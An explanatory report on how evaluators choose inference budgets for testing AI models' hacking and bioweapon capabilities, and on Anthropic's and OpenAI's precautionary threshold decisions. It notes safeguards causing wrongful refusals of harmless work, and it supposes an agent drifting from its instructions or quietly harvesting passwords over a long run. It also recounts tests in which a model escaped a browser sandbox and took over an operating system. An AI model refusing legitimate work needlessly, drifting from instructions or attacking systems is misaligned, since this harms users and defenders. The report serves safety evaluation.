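Individual attempts are fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid around $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of the cyber suite in McFadyen and colleagues' study, would cost about $3,600. If costs rose in proportion to the token limit, the same test would cost about $71,000 at a billion tokens and $710,000 at ten billion. Evaluators would have to pay this for every model, without knowing beforehand which budget would be the last.

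AISI's optstop tool can save some of the money by ending repeated runs of a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks, including sets of mathematics and science questions. But optstop doesn't shorten individual runs. It also needs more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, so evaluators should expect smaller savings when measuring the rare successes that matter most for a threshold.

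### Projecting from affordable budgets

Brown published an essay in June 2026 on why the industry's usual grids of benchmark scores are broken, and discussed it that month in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast episode. He had already given a talk on the subject at a workshop in April, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026). (Test-time compute is another name for inference compute.)

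In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown wrote that developers usually run dangerous-capability tests on budgets under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, at least 100,000 times as much. Evaluators are unlikely to measure scores at that budget for every new model, so he recommends that safety evaluations project how scores would rise with more test-time compute.

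Brown makes three proposals in the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a later talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute, since a single number doesn't show how a model responds to a larger budget. He also wants benchmarks and developers' preparedness frameworks updated to allow for realistic high-compute use.

For a threshold decision, an evaluator might test at one, five and twenty-five million tokens per attempt, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the target budget. She would report the projected score as a range, because the measurements and the shape of the curve are uncertain. The safety margin is the difference between the measured score and the projected one. It is large for a model that uses extra compute well and close to zero for one whose score has levelled off.

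Falling prices make it harder to choose a target budget. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million to obtain today might cost $100 next year. He sees this as a reason to run some very expensive tests now, since they show early what ordinary users will soon be able to afford. Falling prices also make projections go out of date. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, an attacker with the same money can buy ten times as many, so the developer has to project scores to a token budget ten times larger.

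AISI is developing methods for forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but it still lists as an open question whether such forecasts can work. The practical disagreement is about what to do before anyone has answered it. A developer with a release in two weeks can't wait for a validated method, and probably can't test with a budget large enough for scores to level off either. For that developer, a projection with a wide range is more useful than a small-budget score with no range, provided decision-makers pay attention to the top of the range.

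Tommaso Cerruti of ETH Zürich made a related argument in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), but focused more on how attackers behave than on how a model's scores rise with budget. An attacker can generate many variants of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and move money towards whichever approach is working. If the payoff is large enough, heavy spending is rational. Cerruti therefore wants evaluators to include test-time compute in the threat model (their description of who might attack and with what resources), assess risk at several levels of effort, and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

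Like pass@k, a simple projection doesn't account for attackers who change their prompt or method as they go, so it could understate their success rate. Evaluators could include an adaptive search in their tests and plot the results against the total budget it uses, but they would then be measuring their own skill at searching as well as the model's capability.

### The Deep Think release

Brown had made part of his case in February 2026, after Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model does more reasoning on each problem. Google published impressive benchmark scores but no safety results. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests. He complained that companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that disclose nothing avoid it. Google said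 that the upgrade did not trigger any requirements under its safety framework, but that it had done additional testing and would share the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Brown thought the critics were missing the point. He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold (software that organises a model's work) and spend even more on inference could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. Most preparedness frameworks dated from around 2023, before extra inference made such a difference. He suggested that developers estimate what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If they did this routinely, releasing Deep Think would probably have little effect on safety, except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

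Mowshowitz replied that Google should have done more testing either way. If outsiders could build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it released that model, and other companies should have done the same with their own models. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty of using $1,000 of inference well is working out how. A product that does this work for them gives malicious users an ability they previously had only in theory.

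Both men were assuming that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which was already public. A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, which Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes as the core intelligence behind Deep Think's results. Outsiders therefore could not have reproduced the upgrade by spending more on the old model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and Deep Think 84.6%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for about 46 points of the 53.5-point difference. This weakens Brown's defence of the release, though not his recommendation. A projection is valid only for the model it was measured on, so a developer that changes the model has to measure a new curve.

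Score gains from extra inference in one domain may not carry over to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation based mainly on Deep Think mode. Because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, Google did additional testing of 3.1 Pro in that domain, with and without Deep Think. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think showed no sign of greater cyber capability. An evaluator who had seen Deep Think improve puzzle scores and projected a similar rise in hacking ability would have been wrong. But the card doesn't state how many tokens or dollars "high levels" means, so outsiders can't tell up to what budget the finding holds.

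### A worked projection

AISI offers a hypothetical that is convenient for showing how a projection works. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt might reach 30% with 50 million. In its own cyber tests, AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so that each doubling added about the same number of points. Assume that this holds for the hypothetical model. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or 1.40 tenfold steps, which gives

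slope = (30 − 5) / 1.40 ≈ 18 points per tenfold increase.

Going from 50 million to 1 billion tokens is a 20-fold increase, or 1.30 tenfold steps, so the projected score is 30 + 1.30 × 18, or about 53%.

Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate and the target budget is 1 billion tokens per attempt. A team that tested only at 2 million tokens would find the model 45 points below the threshold and release it without much discussion. A team that tested at 50 million would find it 20 points below, still outside the 15-point margin in the earlier fixed-rule example. The projection to 1 billion puts the model over the threshold, so the developer would need the stronger safeguards before release. This result depends on the target budget, because the projected line crosses 50% at about 660 million tokens. With a target of 500 million, the projected score would have been 48%.

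The result also depends on the curve's shape after the last measurement. All four curves in the table pass through 30% at 50 million tokens, and the straight line and the S-shaped curve also pass through 5% at 2 million.

| Shape of the curve beyond 50 million tokens | Score at 1 billion | Tokens per attempt needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 53% | About 660 million |
| Slope falls by half | 42% | About 8.6 billion |
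| No further gain | 30% | Never reaches it |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | 75% | About 180 million |

If the curve flattens soon after 50 million, the model stays below the threshold and the developer would add unnecessary safeguards. But the straight line isn't a worst case, because scores could rise faster along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Such a curve starts slowly, is steepest at 50% and flattens out near 100%, so a model that has gone from 5% to 30% is just entering the steep part.

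An extra measurement between the two budgets would usually not show which curve is right. At 10 million tokens, the straight line predicts a score of 17% and the logistic curve 13%, and a hundred attempts are usually too few to tell those apart, although the two curves differ by 22 points at a billion. Even if the line is straight, random error leaves a wide 95% range for the projected score, from roughly 36% to 71% with 100 independent attempts at each of the two original budgets. The evaluator could truthfully report that the model might be well above the threshold, but not that it had crossed it.

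A straight line also can't hold indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. This one reaches that limit a little under four tenfold steps beyond 50 million tokens. Brown's gap between a $100 test and an attacker with $10 million is five tenfold steps, so extending the line that far would give a score of about 119%. A projection over that distance depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

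Some evidence suggests that scores rise more slowly at larger budgets on open-ended tasks, where a solution can always be improved. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions with Elo, a chess scoring system based on head-to-head comparisons, and tracked how the ratings changed as agents used more tokens. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than they would have by using the same tokens on independent attempts. This suggests that an attacker with a large budget would at some point stop extending one attempt and start new ones. The finding doesn't translate into a success rate, because Elo measures a solution's quality only relative to others.

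The worked projection of 53% is for one long attempt, so it doesn't cover that attacker. A billion tokens is enough for one attempt of a billion tokens or twenty attempts of 50 million. Twenty attempts might solve nearly every task or still only 30% of them, depending on how the model's successes are spread across tasks, as with the two benchmarks where the single-attempt score was 1%. Evaluators would therefore need a separate curve for the number of attempts.

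### Behaviour that takes a month to appear

Brown accepts that projection has a limit. In his Stanford slides, he considers hypothetical models that can work for months and keep a trillion tokens in context. He writes that the only way to know for sure what such a model can do after a month, or how it will behave, is to run it for a month.

Projection works when the behaviour being measured already appears at small budgets and increases with budget. Some behaviour may appear only in long runs. An agent might spend three weeks collecting passwords across a company's network before it has enough access to do any damage, or it might slowly drift from its instructions as it comes to rely on its own earlier notes. In shorter runs, evaluators would record zero at every budget, so they would also project zero for larger budgets.

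Spending more money doesn't solve this, because running thirty copies for a day is not the same as running one copy for thirty days. Outside testers are especially constrained, since the longest recent access period on miclchen's list was four weeks, which would barely fit one such run and leave no time to repeat it after a fault. A developer that keeps control of its model could limit customers' agents to run lengths it has already tested, and raise the limit as its own longer runs finish. Users could partly evade the limit by saving an agent's notes and starting a new run from them, so the developer would have to test that too.

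## Setting the budget by what a real user could spend

A month-long attempt, or a thousand short ones, matters to a safety decision only if somebody would pay for it. Some evaluators would therefore set the target budget at what a relevant attacker could spend. The capability threshold would then specify an actor and a budget, such as a criminal group with $10,000, and evaluators would not have to allow for attempts that cost more.

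A test run on a much smaller budget than a real user's can show no successes on a task that the user would probably complete. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 0.1% of its attempts and each attempt costs $10, so a success costs $10,000 on average. An evaluator who spends $500 on 50 attempts has about a 95% chance (0.999^50) of seeing no success, and would probably report a success rate of zero. A modestly funded group with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts, which gives it a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once.

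### Cost per success

The $10,000 in the example is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposed the measure in December 2025. *When Success Rates Mislead* reports results for a leading model on two of the company's own challenges. On one, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On the other, which required moving between machines on a network and exploiting a known flaw, the success rate was higher, at 4.16%, but each attempt cost $40.18, so a success cost $965.

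Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks like these as practically solved because many attackers could afford them. It found that published evaluations mostly omit cost, though it cites the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as exceptions.

The $10 price in the example is realistic because it matches the average AISI paid per attempt in its cyber tests. According to AISI, Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per attempt in the same project and paid under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. Vauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* recounts second-hand a real search on the scale of the example, in which about 1,000 attempts, for under $20,000 in total, found a software bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

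If evaluators spend S on a task and every attempt fails, they can't calculate a cost per success, but they can put a lower limit on it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np = 3. At that success rate, the cost per success is S/3, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that a success costs at least about that much.

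The evaluator who spent $500 in the example can therefore claim only that a success costs more than about $170. To show that it costs more than $10,000, she would have to spend $30,000 on that one task without succeeding, three times the budget of the user she is worried about. Irregular asks evaluators to report what they spent on unsolved tasks, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule used in the example, the lower limits on the cost of a success would be about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second.

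### When to stop an attempt

The cost per success also depends on how long evaluators let each attempt run. AISI expects it to be very high at small token budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, and to fall as the budget grows. It eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges.

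Suppose attempts capped at $2 succeed 1% of the time, attempts capped at $10 succeed 10%, and attempts capped at $50 succeed 20%. If every attempt uses its full cap, the cost per success is $200, $100, and $250, respectively. Raising the cap from $10 to $50 adds ten successes per hundred attempts for an extra $4,000, or $400 each. A user could get successes for $100 each by starting new $10 attempts instead. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the current average.

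An evaluator who sets the spending cap per attempt too high can overstate what an attacker would pay for a success. In Irregular's network challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while most failed attempts ran to the cap. If every success had come within the first $15, stopping all attempts there would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $350. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets and looking for the minimum.

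The budget that gives the lowest cost per success on one task may be far too small for another. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no success until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could not have calculated a cost per success for those tasks, even if that budget gave the lowest cost per success across the whole suite.

Evaluators can estimate the whole curve from one set of long attempts by counting how many had succeeded at each point. But this can mislead, as METR explained in a July 2026 note on capability metrics. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so the first day of a week-long attempt isn't equivalent to a one-day attempt. METR suggests telling agents their budget in advance.

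### Fixing the money or fixing the score

METR's note describes two ways to reduce a capability curve to a number. Evaluators can fix the spending and report the score, as most do now, or fix the score and report the least spending that reaches it. *Beyond Success Rate*, by Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), takes the first approach, comparing security agents at fixed cost levels on both attack and defense tasks. Cost per success belongs with the second approach. METR cites an equivalent measure, cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success.

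For independent attempts at a single task, it is easy to convert between the two. If C is the cost per success and a user has a budget B, then

chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−B/C),

as long as each attempt is cheap compared with B and rarely succeeds. A user who can spend a tenth of C has about a 10% chance, one who can spend C has 63%, and one who can spend three times C has 95%. A threshold defined as even odds for a group with $10,000 is therefore the same as a cost per success of about $14,400.

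This makes cost per success the more useful figure to publish, since readers worried about different actors can each put in their own budget. But cost per success has no finite value for a task the model can't do at any price, and METR sees some reason to think that new models improve most on such tasks, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached on any budget. A developer that tracked only how much cheaper already-solved tasks had become would miss this progress.

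### Whose budget counts

Irregular has in mind attackers who have no state backing, try many targets and need only occasional success. It thinks they could afford an operation costing $100 or even $1,000. In the example, $1,000 pays for 100 attempts and gives about a 10% chance of success.

A state could spend far more. With $10 million, Brown's figure for a determined state, it could make a million attempts at $10 each, and any success rate above about three in a million would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. To rule out a rate that low for a single task, an evaluator would need a million failures in a row, which would also cost $10 million. Evaluators who choose a state as the relevant actor can't realistically test at its budget, so they need a projection or some other way to decide.

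Irregular argues for concentrating on smaller actors because expert groups with substantial resources can already carry out targeted attacks, so AI would make a bigger difference by letting people who previously lacked the skill carry out complex attacks at scale. This argument is good when applied to hacking tasks that states already do well. It is weaker for harms that even a state would struggle to cause today, and Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a team with millions of dollars. The choice of actor has to depend on the harm, even when that makes the target budget too large to test.

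A budget based on one user also ignores how many users there are. If 1,000 people each spend $100 on the task in the example, each has only about a 1% chance of success, but together they make 10,000 attempts and can expect ten successes. The model would still count as safe under a threshold written for a lone attacker with $100. If a single success would be a disaster, the target budget should be closer to what all the likely attackers would spend in total.

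An attacker's budget also depends on the profit from each attack. A criminal group that earns $50,000 from each success can pay $10,000 for it and use the proceeds to fund the next one, so its savings are a poor guide to what it will eventually spend.

Even after choosing an actor, evaluators need some margin for differences between their tests and real attacks. Irregular recommends a buffer because attackers may have better agents or cheaper ways to get good results from a model. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also want evaluators to assess cyber risk within an adversary's compute budget. Their paper, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, reports that they improved an agent's cyber capabilities by over 40% compared with the baseline, and that repeatedly refining the prompt showed the most potential for risk.

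The error can also go the other way. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents solved nine of ten challenges, but the cost per success was 2 to 2.5 times higher when they had to find their own targets within a wide domain. If the same increase applied to the example, a success would cost $20,000 to $25,000. Evaluators who base the budget on what a real user could spend therefore still need a safety margin, but they can state it in dollars and check it against experiments like these.

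### How long the limit lasts

Even a well-chosen budget buys more attempts as prices fall. In the example, a user with $1,000 has a 10% chance. If the price falls fivefold in a year, she can make 500 attempts and has a 39% chance. If it falls tenfold, she can make 1,000 and has a 63% chance, the same chance that the user with $10,000 has now.

Both rates come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), who estimated in *The Price of Progress* how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks and the closest of the three to hacking,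 the central estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while an attacker would look for the cheapest one that works. This difference explains only part of the gap, because by Zhu's measure the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 also fell by only about 37% a year.

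Zhu also measured prices per token, which don't account for changes in how many tokens a task takes. Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task were too uncertain to tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that formed the cost frontier in a competing study by Epoch AI.

That study, from September 2026, found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports that the study used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens each model needed. The cost fell by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached a given score, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. If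 dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, their cost falls fastest just after a leading model's release, when its evaluation is still recent.

The table applies these rates to the example, assuming that the cost of succeeding at a hacking task falls as quickly as the prices in each study. None of the studies measured hacking tasks.

| Yearly price fall | Source | Cost per success after one year | After two years | Time until a success costs $1,000 |
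|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (40%) | Zhu, per token | $6,000 | $3,600 | 4.5 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | $2,000 | $400 | 17 months |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | $1,000 | $100 | 12 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI | $770 | $59 | 11 months |

The lower three rows are the better guide to what an attacker looking for the lowest price would pay, because they follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. The declines they show are far smaller than the 10,000-fold drop in Brown's illustration, where the cost of a capability falls from $1 million to $100 in a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on prices per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance.

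Most of these price falls come from new models. Zhu found that models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year. A developer that tests each new model, including the small and cheap ones, with the same dollar budget would therefore catch much of the decline as it happens. Each generation would still need its own test. Redwood Research found that the length of task that models can usually complete for between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost still doubled about every three months.

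The price of a tested model sometimes falls sharply. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after introducing them. For the smallest, Luna, the price of input tokens fell from $1 to $0.20 per million, according to the software developer Willison (2026). If the rest of the bill fell in proportion, a success that cost $10,000 in a test at launch would have cost $2,000 after the cut. Irregular suggests re-running tests regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can update the figures. A developer sets its own prices, so it could recalculate the cost of a success before announcing a cut.

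### Failures that cost more than tokens

The simple calculation counts only the $10 lost on each failure. In a real attack, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close that route for good. For a state, it can also have political consequences. Irregular accepts that cost per success is a poor measure in such cases, where an attacker needs a high chance of success within a few attempts.

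Suppose that each failed attempt in the example carries a 1% risk that the defenders notice and block the route. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%,

however much money she has. On average, she would make about 91 attempts before she either succeeded or lost access, at a cost of roughly $910. A test that allowed for a $10 million budget would greatly overstate the danger to this one target. But an attacker with thousands of equally vulnerable targets could move to the next one after each detection, and she would still pay about $10,000 in tokens per success. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software can also fail without anyone noticing.

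In laboratory work, failures use up materials and time. METR says that expenditure should ideally include the cost of the model and all other costs, such as running experiments. If testing each of the model's suggestions took $2,000 of materials and a week of work, a 0.1% success rate would mean about $2 million and 19 years of one person's labour per success. If the model's tokens added $10 per attempt, making them ten times cheaper would save only $9 of the $2,010 total.

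## Treating a threshold as reached when tests cannot rule it out

A fixed margin, a projected curve and an attacker's budget all depend on an estimate of how far a test falls short of real use. A developer can avoid making that estimate by applying the stronger safeguards whenever its tests can't rule out the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made decisions this way since May 2025, though neither gave too few test attempts as the reason.

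### Who has to prove what

If a developer adds safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous, weak or limited testing makes it more likely that the developer can release the model without them. Requiring the developer to show that the capability is absent reverses this. The safeguards then stay on when the evidence is weak, and the burden of uncertainty falls on the company that controls access to the model and pays for the tests.

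Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to apply the higher standard until it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. To follow this rule, staff only had to recognise that their evidence was inconclusive, not predict the result of the thousandth attempt.

The case for treating the threshold as reached is strongest when one mistake would do far more harm than the other. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 times as much damage as applying them needlessly (an invented ratio), effective safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%. A developer can tell without a forecast that it can't be 99.9% sure the model isn't dangerous. It still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, but a rough answer is enough when the harms are this unequal.

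### The decisions in biology

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first of these cases. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

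Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold. It said such evaluations are inherently hard and take longer to settle as models get closer to a threshold. Its account of the decision does not include a number of attempts. The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need for them, partly to get practice with them.

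The decision put Opus 4 under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, began blocking a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It protected the model's weights from theft with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems storing them.

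OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In tests, the model scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but it correctly answered four of ten questions that needed deep literature searches, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. Two virologists spent about ten hours probing the model, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each.

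OpenAI's reason was that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and a series of minor improvements could take a model over the threshold without any one of them looking important. This is a good reason to distrust a simple comparison with a model already judged safe, because each new model can pass that comparison while the series moves towards the threshold.

OpenAI called its test results a lower bound, since longer attempts or better prompting might reveal more capability. It also warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow when a model has had few attempts at a problem and nearly always fails it. But it presented these as general cautions and did not base the High classification on them. They applied equally to its hacking tests, where it gave the model 16 attempts at each challenge, reported pass@12, and concluded that the model was below High.

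Because of the classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse potentially dangerous biology requests and sent suspicious ones to experts for review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommended the approach to other developers in *Risky Business*. OpenAI then applied the same logic to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

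### The decisions in cybersecurity

OpenAI had a more formal procedure by February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a preset score called a canary threshold. The model had 16 attempts at each challenge in a set of professional hacking puzzles, again scored by pass@12. It had three attempts at each of 34 flawed web applications, scored by pass@1. It also had 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated network attacks, where one success counted as a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three tests. It passed 12 of the simulated attacks, up from eight for its predecessor.

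OpenAI regards these scores as necessary for the High level but not sufficient. The simulated networks lacked the clutter of a real network and had no defenders who might notice an intruder and disrupt the attack. The model also solved none of Irregular's longer multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI was unsure because the model had passed tests that were easier than real attacks. Unspent budget raises the opposite doubt, that a model that failed might have passed with more attempts.

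The High classification brought in automated monitoring of conversations, penalties for accounts that repeatedly broke the rules, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier features. It was also easy to misread as a confirmed result. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High, although the company had said only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

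Astra is the only case in which a firm finding followed. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level. The statement included no scores or sampling budgets and did not cite limited testing. Besides pausing non-compliant work, OpenAI began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions in every setting where the model could use tools, including training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would also slow development until it had the right safeguards.

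The evidence for the designation on 1 September was much more detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports full marks on 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each, although the company suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. Astra also solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering problems within four attempts. OpenAI's experts then had it attack real software without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

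If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days. Some of the tightening would have happened anyway, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already prompted stricter rules for training. Even so, Astra is the best example of what the approach can achieve. OpenAI later concluded that the suspicion was right, and acting on it early caused a delay of weeks.

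OpenAI has since set a similar requirement for evidence about how its models behave. In November 2026, it said a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. OpenAI also now uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while working to meet its standards.

### Whether the rule always applies

Taken literally, the rule would require safeguards for almost every model. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is exactly at the hypothetical threshold, with even odds of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, ten failed attempts would lower that chance only to about 9.9%. A developer that tolerates a 0.1% risk would have to add safeguards to that model and to a far weaker one with the same ten failures, so the rule doesn't help developers decide where to put safeguards.

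Developers have not applied this rule to every model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which it evaluated alongside Opus 4, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. It also ruled out High in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, using tests that included 20 internal research problems scored by pass@1. In each case where a developer did apply the rule as a precaution, it had seen grounds for suspicion, such as a jump over an earlier model or a model passing every canary.

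Canary tests can also sometimes rule out a capability in a few attempts. If any model at the threshold would solve a certain prerequisite task half the time, it would fail ten attempts in a row only 0.1% of the time, so a model that fails all ten is very unlikely to be at the threshold. But this works only if models at the threshold are reliable at the prerequisite. A model could reach the invented threshold by succeeding about 9% of the time at each of three independent steps, which gives it roughly a 0.07% chance of completing all three. That model would fail all ten attempts at any given step 39% of the time.

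So the version that developers use avoids the objection but does little to account for untested attempts. A model that fails every attempt and looks much like its predecessor raises no suspicion, even if it would succeed once in a thousand attempts. Whether a model passes a canary also depends on how many attempts it gets, as its score did in the hacking example for fixed margins.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, a skill it measures with the web application test. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts on each of 34 applications, the gap is about three successes out of 102, which could be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly improved on the network scenarios, so the different classifications may still have been right, but a developer that relies on canaries should say how much chance variation it allows for.

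### What needless safeguards cost

Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary still get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's classifiers need extra computing power, and the company accepts that they will sometimes flag harmless content. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that monitors send requests with a suspected cyber risk to a less capable model, and predicts that this will affect a very small share of traffic. OpenAI warned that its checks for Astra might interrupt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity and would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

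The Astra system card gives some idea of the trade-off in biology. On the most severe test prompts, unsafe answers fell from 5.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. On harmless prompts, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. That trade-off is well worth making if the model could help someone make a weapon, but otherwise biologists face twice as many wrongful refusals with no safety benefit. The test prompts don't show how often wrongful refusals happen in ordinary use.

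Developers can make precautionary safeguards less burdensome by varying how strict they are. OpenAI tightened its internal controls on Astra while the evidence was preliminary, then limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers when it made the designation. It also trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers but continues to monitor them. These arrangements let a developer act on weak evidence without restricting every customer equally, though people doing legitimate work outside an approved organisation benefit less.

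Treating a threshold as reached also does little good if the resulting safeguards are weak. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the July 2025 release, argued that OpenAI's required security standard was vague and that outsiders had practically no way to disprove a claim to have met it. A developer could then get credit for caution by treating a threshold as reached, while changing very little.

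### Testing after the safeguards are on

A developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to run another thousand attempts, because the result may not change what it does. OpenAI's reports are consistent with this worry. They list seven biology evaluations for ChatGPT agent, including work by outside experts, but only four for GPT-5.3-Codex, all of them sets of questions. However, GPT-5.3-Codex was built for coding, so a shorter list might have been reasonable anyway.

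Developers have a reason to keep testing, because a model might reach the next threshold. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to establish that it did not need the even stricter ASL-4 standard. OpenAI retired two of its High-level hacking tests once models had nearly mastered them, and adopted harder ones for Astra. It also built new biology tests aimed at the Critical level. In one, a model predicts how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored 0.42 on it, below the provisional threshold of 0.75. Tests like these can show whether a model needs more safeguards, but they are less useful for finding out whether it needed the existing ones.

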